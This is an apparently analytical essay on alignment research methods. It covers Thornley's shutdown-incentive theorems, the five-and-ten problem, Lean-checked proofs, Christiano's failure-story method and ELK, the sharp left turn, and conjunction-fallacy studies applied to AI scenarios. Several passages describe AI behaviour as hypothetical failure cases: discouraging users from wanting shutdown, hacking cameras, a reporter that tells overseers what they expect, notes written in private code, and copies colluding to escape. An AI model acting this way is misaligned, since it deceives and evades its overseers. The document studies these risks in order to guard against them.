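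Other commenters denied that indifference was the right aim, since a good agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. Thorstad makes a similar point against Thornley's First Theorem, using the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to shut down gives an AI evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an AI that respects human wishes will also care about the request itself. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the theorem shows that agents will defy requests. But a dog that obeys commands still has a reason to eat where its owner can't see. One commenter raised the same worry about AI, that an agent that would rather keep running but will stop if users want it to has an incentive to keep them from wanting it to stop.

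### The five-and-ten problem

The next mistake is so odd that almost nobody would think of it without formal notation. A program may take one of two bills on a table, a $5 or a $10. It has access to its own source code and a description of what is on the table. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

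The program seems sure to take the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
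5. Therefore, if the program can find a proof of S, S is true. The program can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
6. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
7. So a proof of S exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

(A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, so step 6 needs a more careful version of the theorem.)

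The same argument doesn't work for the $10 because the program searches first for a proof that favours the $5, and takes the $5 as soon as it finds one. If it searched first for a proof that favours the $10, the argument would lead it to take the $10.

People who meet the problem in words tend to reject it, often for good reasons. In the informal version, the agent knows that it maximises money, so it infers that if it took the $5, the $5 must have been the better choice. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this premise a sleight of hand, because an agent that takes $5 over $10 is not maximising money. That is a good objection to the story, but the program above doesn't rely on that premise. Nor does the argument require a formal system to prove something false, as a reader in the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* thought. S is true because the program never takes the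 $10, which makes every statement of the form "if it takes the $10, then ..." true, including "if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

The error arises because an agent deciding whether to take the $10 needs to know what *would* happen if it did, and the "if" of formal logic doesn't provide this. The notation hid an assumption about what "if" means, as the vertical bar did in the corrigibility formula, but it also made it possible to trace the assumption's consequences to a definite wrong answer.

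One fix is to make the program choose the other bill at random 1% of the time. If taking the $10 yielded nothing, a program that usually took the $5 would average 0.99 × $5 = $4.95. It actually averages 0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $10 = $5.05, so the spurious claim is no longer self-fulfilling. But choosing actions at random will occasionally lead an agent to do something irreversible, such as switching itself off.

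*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent should instead consider altered copies of itself, each of which takes one action immediately. The copy that takes the $10 gets $10, which solves this case. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent would take both boxes if the predictor had studied the original program, but only one if it had studied the copy.

In *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that people reasoning in words tend to let their existing beliefs steer them, which psychologists call belief bias. Manipulating symbols by fixed rules, without attending to their meaning, weakens this bias. Everyone knows that $10 is better than $5, so someone reasoning in words is likely to dismiss the argument at step 2. In *Formalization in Philosophy* (2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson weighs the benefits of formalization against its drawbacks.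 Formal models simplify, and the people who build them can become absorbed in questions about the model and neglect the concepts it was meant to clarify. Hansson wants them to discuss openly how the model relates to those concepts. In the five-and-ten problem, that discussion would have to start with how the model treats the word "if".

### What happens when a computer checks the proof

People also make mistakes with symbols, and a recent project gives a rough idea of how often. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents took a proof of roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 authors and rewrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proof shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the *finite simple groups*, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. Most of the problems the agents found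 were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy, or about one every 440 pages.

The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom found a new proof. Specialists had correctly believed the theorem for forty years, even though its published proof was wrong.

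Leaving out an assumption can make a theorem false. One theorem about actor-critic learning, a standard way to train systems by reward, is supposed to guarantee that learning settles down. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* shows that the theorem as usually stated is false because it omits the assumption that certain quantities stay bounded. Sometimes experts already know about a gap. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Axiom's system flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann stated in 1976 but never proved. When the Harvard economist Scott Kominers called his colleagues, they told him that Aumann knew the proof was missing.

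Some alignment work has now gone through the same process. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate, to learn when AI systems assigned to check one another might collude instead. One program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem shows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the reasoning seems circular. The same kind of reasoning that cost the other program $5 leads these two to cooperate.

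DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. No one knew how they would play against each other until Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, along with a refutation of an example in an earlier paper. Where a result depends on an unsolved question about proof lengths, their Lean theorem includes that dependence explicitly.

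The swap works because Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which the symbols for the two actions are interchangeable. The earlier paper had left the proof system partly unspecified, so they claim to have settled the problem only for their own system. The result doesn't show whether AI systems that inspect each other are anything like DupocBot.

Other projects leave more of the argument unchecked. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models penalties under human oversight of AI, has seventeen Lean theorems about the ordering of its quantities. Some of its inequalities remain unchecked, but it makes clear which parts are checked. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) makes a bolder claim. It checks the classic theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, and presents this as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But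 the theorem is decades old and few people doubted it. Lean can't settle the questions that are in doubt, which are whether AI systems satisfy the axioms and whether the code's definition of "aligned preferences" captures what anyone wants.

### Who checks the definitions?

Confirming that a formal statement means what readers think it means can take a lot of reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives Axiom's theorem as an example. The file that states it draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This makes sense for a complete list of groups, since leaving one out by mistake would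 make the statement false. A proof would be much less reassuring for a theorem about safety, because too weak a definition of "safe" makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different result from the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume so.

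The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the computer accepts it. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, so the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. The computer's check therefore supports the statement in the Lean file, but not the written argument for it.

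Software can reduce how much a person has to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) starts from a theorem and discards everything used only in its proof, leaving the definitions that could change its meaning. Someone still has to read those definitions. The checker can also be wrong, though this is a smaller worry. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

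### A complaint about agent foundations

Much of this work belongs to *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents. In 2026 a researcher new to the field complained on the forum LessWrong that reading it felt like studying the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote pseudo-algebraic formulas about desire. The researcher found it hard to trace an argument back to its assumptions and wanted theories tied to explicit axioms. One example was a series of posts on "boundaries" that began with an employee keeping work separate from home life and ended with a statistical formula that seemed more precise than the idea behind it.

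Some readers replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so theory has to come first. One reader listed researchers in the field who write plainly and state their assumptions, and another saw a tension in accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much formality. Both charges can be true, because a formula can be exact while its connection to the original idea is loose, which is close to Hansson's worry.

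Thornley's work is a clear counterexample to the first charge. He names every condition and asks whether a designer could drop it, which is why Thorstad could say exactly where he disagreed. Explicit axioms do less to answer the second charge. One sympathetic reader described ending a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo by asking whether any of it matters. The theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 researchers have been able to test them on language models. This reader wanted to know, for instance, whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory, but had found little work that went beyond asking the models questions.

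## How does a concrete failure story test an alignment proposal?

Agent foundations looks for theories that apply to any agent, whereas Paul Christiano takes one specific way of training an AI and tries to tell a story in which it goes badly wrong. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with such an AI. The method must also be competitive, because developers might not use one that made their systems much weaker or more expensive.

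He alternates between proposing a method and telling a story about how it fails. If he can't think of a story, he adds detail to the method, which makes failures easier to find. If he can, he adds detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world. Then he revises whichever one failed. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survives this process.

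One failure story is enough to reject a method, so each round of proposing and rejecting goes quickly. If a method survives, that only means nobody has thought of a failure yet. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments that a method is safe, followed by years of people trying and failing to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof.

In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-rated video. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan to hack the cameras so that they show something pleasant but false. Christiano checks the story by filling in details. Perhaps the AI's job is to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens security holes that nobody recognises, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside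 attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that measure how good the cluster is. Christiano wasn't sure whether or when this would happen, but he could find no contradiction in it, so he rejected the training method.

### The AI that simulates atoms

A later proposal, *imitative generalization*, is meant to make the AI's knowledge readable. It searches for a model that a person can understand, finds plausible and can use to predict the videos herself. If she can follow the model, she can hopefully tell when it predicts a hacked camera. Ordinary training selects whichever model predicts the data best, even if no human could understand it.

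In Christiano's failure story, the AI's best model describes the world atom by atom. The AI can read the video data directly off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores the video, without working out which atoms make up a person or a camera. Suppose the atomic model takes 1,000 pages to write down, and a dictionary linking atoms to familiar objects takes another 50. The dictionary doesn't improve the predictions, so a search that favours simpler models leaves it out. The person ends up with a model that predicts every pixel but doesn't show her whether anyone has hacked the camera.

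Christiano then looked more closely and found that the story was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else. AIXI, an idealised learner that cannot be part of any environment it considers, has a similar problem. The problem is easy to miss in the phrase "the AI learns a low-level model of the world", but becomes clear when someone asks which objects are in the model.

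An AI that can't simulate every atom has to use shortcuts, but the concepts in those shortcuts could still be lower-level than ours, or simply alien. The dictionary would then add length without improving the predictions, as before. Christiano thought this repaired story could probably happen, so he went back to revising the proposal. Finding the flaw in the first version was still useful, because it showed that the conclusion required only a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, not a simulation of every atom.

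### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents the method as a game. A *builder* proposes training methods and a *breaker* looks for cases where they fail. People usually call the problem in the title ELK.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, computes what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the best-rated plan. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might swap it for a fake that looks identical on camera. The predictor seems to contain the information needed to tell these plans apart, since it had to compute what the swap would look like, but the problem is how to extract that information.

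The builder first proposes adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builder trains it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, and hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in hard cases.

The breaker now has to describe a case in enough detail to show a failure. Suppose the predictor and people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, but use different variables. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is.

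The builder says training should produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports where it is. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. The table shows how each reporter would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
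|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond (training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals it openly (training) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Someone swaps it for a perfect fake (later) | Diamond | No | Yes |

When the training labels are all correct, both reporters match every label and get the same score. But suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong. The human simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the simulator.

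One possible predictor is enough to defeat the proposal, because the proposal is supposed to work whatever the predictor learns. The builder may still object that the case is unrealistic, and Christiano and colleagues agree that no real AI will reason with one tidy Bayes net. But they think it would be odd for a reporter to be honest about a messy predictor and not about a tidy one. The breaker has shown that this training doesn't guarantee honesty, but only an experiment could show which reporter it would actually produce.

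In the next round, the builder asks one person to operate the vault while trying to fool a second person who is watching, and then to label the video. Say the vault's software has 100 flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter passes training but fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

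The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for outside proposals. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that the team had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of so far. One further idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator says "yes" whenever the video looks fine. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that picks at random among the situations that would fit the video, so its answers vary but are still not honest.

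### How plausible is plausible enough?

Computer scientists often test an algorithm on its worst case, such as a network on which it runs very slowly. They can describe that network completely by listing its points and links. A failure story about the world always leaves something out, so someone has to judge when it has enough detail.

One reader of *My research methodology* argued that if any physically possible failure counts, the method is hard to distinguish from ordinary paranoia, and if only likely failures count, it no longer tests the worst case. Christiano replied that he didn't need a firm line between failures that count and failures that don't. The most plausible remaining failure could become less and less plausible, and the goal was to reach a point where it was obviously absurd.

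Another reader, Rohin Shah, offered a story that seems to defeat every proposal. Developers train a model M with an algorithm A and fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a rule H that works everywhere except in C. Then C happens, and disaster follows. Christiano answered that he basically starts from this story, then tries to work out what about H and C makes the model kill people.

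That is a good answer, because no fact can contradict a story that uses only letters in place of specifics. Facts could contradict the atom story because it named a particular model on a particular computer. But Christiano also admitted that he adds only limited detail before accepting a story as plausible, and that this takes discretion. Shah replied that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions. So two careful people could apply the method to the same proposal and disagree about whether it had failed.

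Even when researchers accept a failure story, they still have to decide what to do next. Shah also asked about *iterated amplification*, an earlier proposal in which AI assistants help people supervise a more capable AI. Years before, people had objected that it would struggle to translate between languages if its human overseers knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later failure story was mostly a clearer version of that objection, and asked what had changed. Christiano said he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he had thought it could work without too many big changes.

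He hopes the standard will become more precise with use. He notes that early cryptographers worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that formal definitions of security gradually developed from this practice.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI, the corrigibility paper's first author, argued that proposals like ELK would fail just when they were most needed. He expects a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. He compares this to human history, in which evolution shaped our instincts slowly, but technological knowledge then grew through culture much faster than our genes could change. An AI might likewise gain abilities by some route other than training, or begin to think in concepts that the reporter can't translate.

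Christiano asked for a concrete case showing what the AI would be computing and why the reporter would lose track of it. He suggested that the AI might search for strategies internally, work out how to think better, or design new algorithms, or that patterns of thought might compete inside it, as if by natural selection. He thought some of these were real problems but saw none that would be fatal to ELK. He suspected that the vagueness of Soares's argument concealed serious holes. He also doubted that anyone had arrived at the sharp left turn by generalising from failed proposals, because existing proposals fail for simpler reasons.

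One critic replied that the hard part may be making a vague worry precise. Someone who works only on failures they can already describe would then never get to the hard part, and would tend to produce plans that ignore unknown dangers. The critic compared Christiano to someone who says we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large trial is finished. Christiano answered with a story about a cryptographer who is trying to block a known way of intercepting messages. A sceptic tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard, which is true but doesn't help her make anything more secure.

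The critic is right that nobody can list every danger in advance, and Christiano agrees. But unknown dangers threaten every plan, so they justify caution about all plans and don't show that ELK in particular will fail. The vaccine comparison is more persuasive, since indirect evidence can justify a belief before a decisive test. With a vaccine, though, people can say what the indirect evidence is and how well that kind of evidence has predicted past results. Soares's comparison with human history rests on a single case, and a training process differs from evolution in many ways.

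Another participant supplied the kind of case Christiano wanted. In it, developers finish training a language model and its reporter, then give the model a goal and some storage. The model writes notes to itself, perhaps in a private code, then tests the ideas in them and improves the notes. It becomes much more capable although its trained parameters never change, and the reporter can no longer report everything the model knows.

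A builder could respond to this story by pointing out that the model has to read its notes to use them, so their meaning must pass through the internal workings that the reporter examines. A breaker could answer that the reporter learned to translate only the concepts the model had during training. It isn't clear who is right, but people could build a small version of this system to find out.

### Predicting the win without the moves

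Some people think a failure story shouldn't be necessary. If you play chess against a much stronger player, you can be confident of losing without knowing how. If you could predict all the winning moves, you would be just as strong. So if we can't describe how a superintelligent AI would get around a safety measure, that is hardly evidence that it couldn't.

This reasoning is sound for chess. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) ≈ 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This forecast can be made without predicting any moves, but it relies on the results of many earlier games, on fixed rules and on both players wanting to win. It no longer applies if the stronger player starts without her queen, and it can't be used to predict what happens when the two players do a crossword together.

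An alignment proposal tries to ensure that the AI isn't our opponent, so if we assume that it will play against us, we have assumed that the proposal failed. The chess argument works much better against plans to contain an AI that is already hostile. Christiano and colleagues use similar reasoning when they decline to rely on extra cameras in the vault. They argue that a sophisticated enough system might fool all the cameras, and they don't feel obliged to say how.

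Christiano's own failure stories also leave out many of the steps the AI takes. His camera-hacking AI gains influence in ways that are "completely incomprehensible and invisible to humans", but the story does explain what the AI learned and why it would choose such a plan. Soares could reasonably leave out how an AI defeats humans after a sharp left turn, but he would still need to explain how it came to oppose them.

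### Examples and general principles

In the published transcripts of their 2021 online conversations, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discuss an argument similar to the one about chess. Yudkowsky suggested that if we can see a way for a superintelligent AI to make some number of paperclips, we should expect it to make at least that many, because it won't miss a strategy that we can see. A specific plan therefore gives a minimum for what we should expect the AI to achieve, even if it would use a different plan.

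Yudkowsky doubted that refuting examples one by one would persuade people. He complained that when you talk someone out of one perpetual motion machine, they come back with a more complicated one. He wanted people to see what all the failures had in common, but he didn't think stating the principle would be enough. He thought they would have to do exercises, and he didn't know which ones to set. He had come to understand his own idea of optimisation only after working through three cases: human intelligence, evolution and a time machine in a story he had written.

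Ngo worried that such principles become less reliable when applied to a messy world. Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated on AI that repeatedly improves itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without this. Yudkowsky replied that his argument could still be true of self-improving AI, and that something else had happened first. In their second conversation, Ngo answered that the forecast had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the argument much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said one should learn to state such premises out loud. The argument had used neither formal notation nor a specific scenario, and only an unexpected event exposed its hidden assumption.

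Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky replied that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. Ngo thought a deep theory should also predict things nobody had noticed. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, humans and natural selection. Ngo found the lack of new predictions more worrying because there were so few examples.

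In one exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. AI has since made that progress, but his view allowed for it, so the result does little to show whether he was right.

Ngo and Yudkowsky seemed to get further when Ngo described a particular system, a planner that writes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, then asked what would happen if somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation. The same planner, with no internal changes, would then be as dangerous as the systems Ngo wanted to avoid. Ngo said they were getting closer to the same page. This was effectively a round of Christiano's game. In the second conversation, it was Yudkowsky who worried that the discussion had become too general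 and suggested starting from specific ideas and shooting them down.

### ARC in 2026

Christiano announced in *returning to arc* (2026) that he was back at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director. ARC's research had changed considerably by then. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a goal the group adopted in 2025, to understand a neural network's outputs better than one can by testing it on random inputs. ARC considered this goal "more concrete" than its earlier ones.

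Researchers usually estimate how often a network misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. An AI that behaves well on every test but badly in one rare situation would pass, much like the human simulator in the vault. ARC wants to estimate the rate of bad behaviour from the network's internal workings instead, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

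The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the difference with a problem about whole numbers. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If we check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, their total is 40.

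Sampling: 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

ARC's approach: 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's approach starts from the guess that the +1s and −1s cancel out, and each checked number changes the estimate only by its own small share. The true average is very close to zero, so this guess does far better than sampling, but it could do terribly on a problem where the numbers didn't cancel. ARC hopes that whenever such a guess fails, some structure explains why, and that pointing out the structure will correct the estimate.

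Failure stories still shape ARC's plan. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters could end up scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore changed its proposal, and now plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears.

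Other parts of the agenda are not yet precise enough to test in this way. One is a method for detecting when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons. According to the Alignment Research Center post, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, though it sounds sensible in English. The group also doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. According to the post, continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag", while finding some would be a big step forward.

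## What do detailed scenarios hide?

Christiano rejects a training method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it fails. Other writers use stories to argue that something will *probably* happen, and then every added detail makes the story less likely. Suppose a story contains ten independent details, each 90% likely. The chance that all ten come true is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A reader who checks the details one at a time will agree with each and may not notice that the whole story is more likely to be wrong than right.

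This calculation can also mislead. Details are seldom independent, and if the first nine make the tenth almost certain, adding the tenth barely lowers the story's probability. More importantly, the ending may not need all ten. If it needs only three, the same calculation gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Before objecting that a story is improbable, one has to work out which details its ending depends on, and this is rarely clear from the story.

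### Linda and the forecasters

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a plain one. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

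Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the longer statement the higher rating. When they asked people which statement they would bet $10 on, the error rate fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it was 36% on the rating version.

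Linda's feminism fits her description, but it doesn't explain why she would work in a bank. In most stories about the future, one event causes the next, and that causal link can produce the same error. Tversky and Kahneman described a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man being over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The students were apparently responding to the link between age and heart attacks.

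The most relevant experiment for AI scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody in the first group could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", since they never saw the other statement. He asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

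The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would have ended relations half the time, the two events together would have had a 0.5% chance, close to the second group's estimate. The first group's estimate would then have been too low because the group hadn't thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

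A large replication gave a mixed result. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people online about Linda and about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Each person estimated how many of 100 such people would fit one label:

| Label | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 9.9 |
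| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 18.8 |
| James: Republicans | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 15.2 |

An extra detail that fit the character made a description of Linda seem more likely, even though asking for a number out of 100 was supposed to prevent this. A fitting detail did not have this effect for James. None of these experiments used forecasts about AI, so they show an error that readers of such forecasts might make, but they don't show how often readers make it.

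### Readers who stop looking for mistakes

A good story may also make readers less critical. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured *transportation*, or absorption in a story, with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. In one experiment, 69 students read a story called "Murder at the Mall", then went back over it and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 on average, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half.

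The experiment doesn't establish that absorption makes people miss errors. Green and Brock tried to control absorption by telling some students to imagine themselves in the story and others to look for difficult words. These instructions didn't reliably change how absorbed the students were, so the comparison is between students whose absorption differed for other reasons. Noticing false notes may have made it harder for some students to become absorbed. The story was also adapted from a true account, so the less absorbed readers may have circled things that were accurate.

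In a later experiment with a different story, Green and Brock did reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs then moved less toward the story. Calling a story fact or fiction generally made little difference to its effect. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications of an earlier study in which students accepted unsupported claims made by characters in a story. Students accepted such claims again, but the replications did not reproduce the earlier finding that this happened only when the story was set at a school other than their own. A disclaimer that a scenario is only illustrative may therefore reduce its influence on readers less than the writer hopes.

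Stories don't always make readers less critical, though. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) compared a story about two parents looking for affordable childcare with a plain argument for the same policies. The story provoked more counterarguments in a national sample of American adults and a sample of state legislators, but not in a third sample recruited online. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which stories provoked slightly fewer counterarguments on average, with large differences between studies. We can't predict from these results whether a legislator who reads a story about an AI takeover will accept it uncritically or argue with it.

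### How Canada's futures added up to 158%

Imagining many scenarios to correct for a single vivid one can lead people to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Consultants sell the exercise as a cure for overconfidence, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested it on political experts. According to Econlib (2006), he asked them to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

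The experts had imagined Quebec seceding, then the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta considered closer ties with the United States. Picturing each possibility made it seem more likely, and Tetlock writes that it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The experts also gave higher probabilities to events that didn't happen, so the exercise made their forecasts less accurate. Tetlock calls open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, because they were the most willing to take odd possibilities seriously.

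Adding up the probabilities exposes this error. If an expert's total is 158%, at least some of the numbers are too high, whatever happens to Canada. Dividing each by 1.58 brings the total to 100%, but this assumes that imagining the scenarios inflated every estimate by the same proportion. When an author publishes only one scenario, readers have no total to check.

### Two copies of one program

Stories can also hide a decision theory, just as the vertical bar in the corrigibility formula did. Imagine two copies of the same program running on separate machines. Each must choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other, and each wants as many points as possible for itself:

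| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the copies have seen slightly different data, so that they make the same choice 99% of the time. A copy that treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do calculates as follows:

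Cooperate: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97

Defect: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04

It cooperates, and its twin almost certainly does too. Under this rule, cooperation is better whenever the two match more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%, so they don't need to be so alike.

A causal reasoner notes that its choice has no effect on the other machine. If the other copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, however similar the copies are. Both copies defect, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box.

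In a story where an AI copies itself onto a thousand servers and the copies work together to escape, the cooperation can hide an assumption about how the copies make decisions. If each copy cares only about its own points, the author is assuming that they reason evidentially, or by some other rule that recommends cooperating with copies of oneself. Readers are unlikely to object, since the copies are all the same AI.

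The author could instead assume that the copies share a goal. If both aim to maximise the *total* score, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one defection is worth 5 and two are worth 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other copy does, so even a causal reasoner cooperates. But two copies of the same program don't necessarily share a goal in this sense. If the program tries to maximise *its own* score, each copy tries to raise a different score.

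### "AI 2027"

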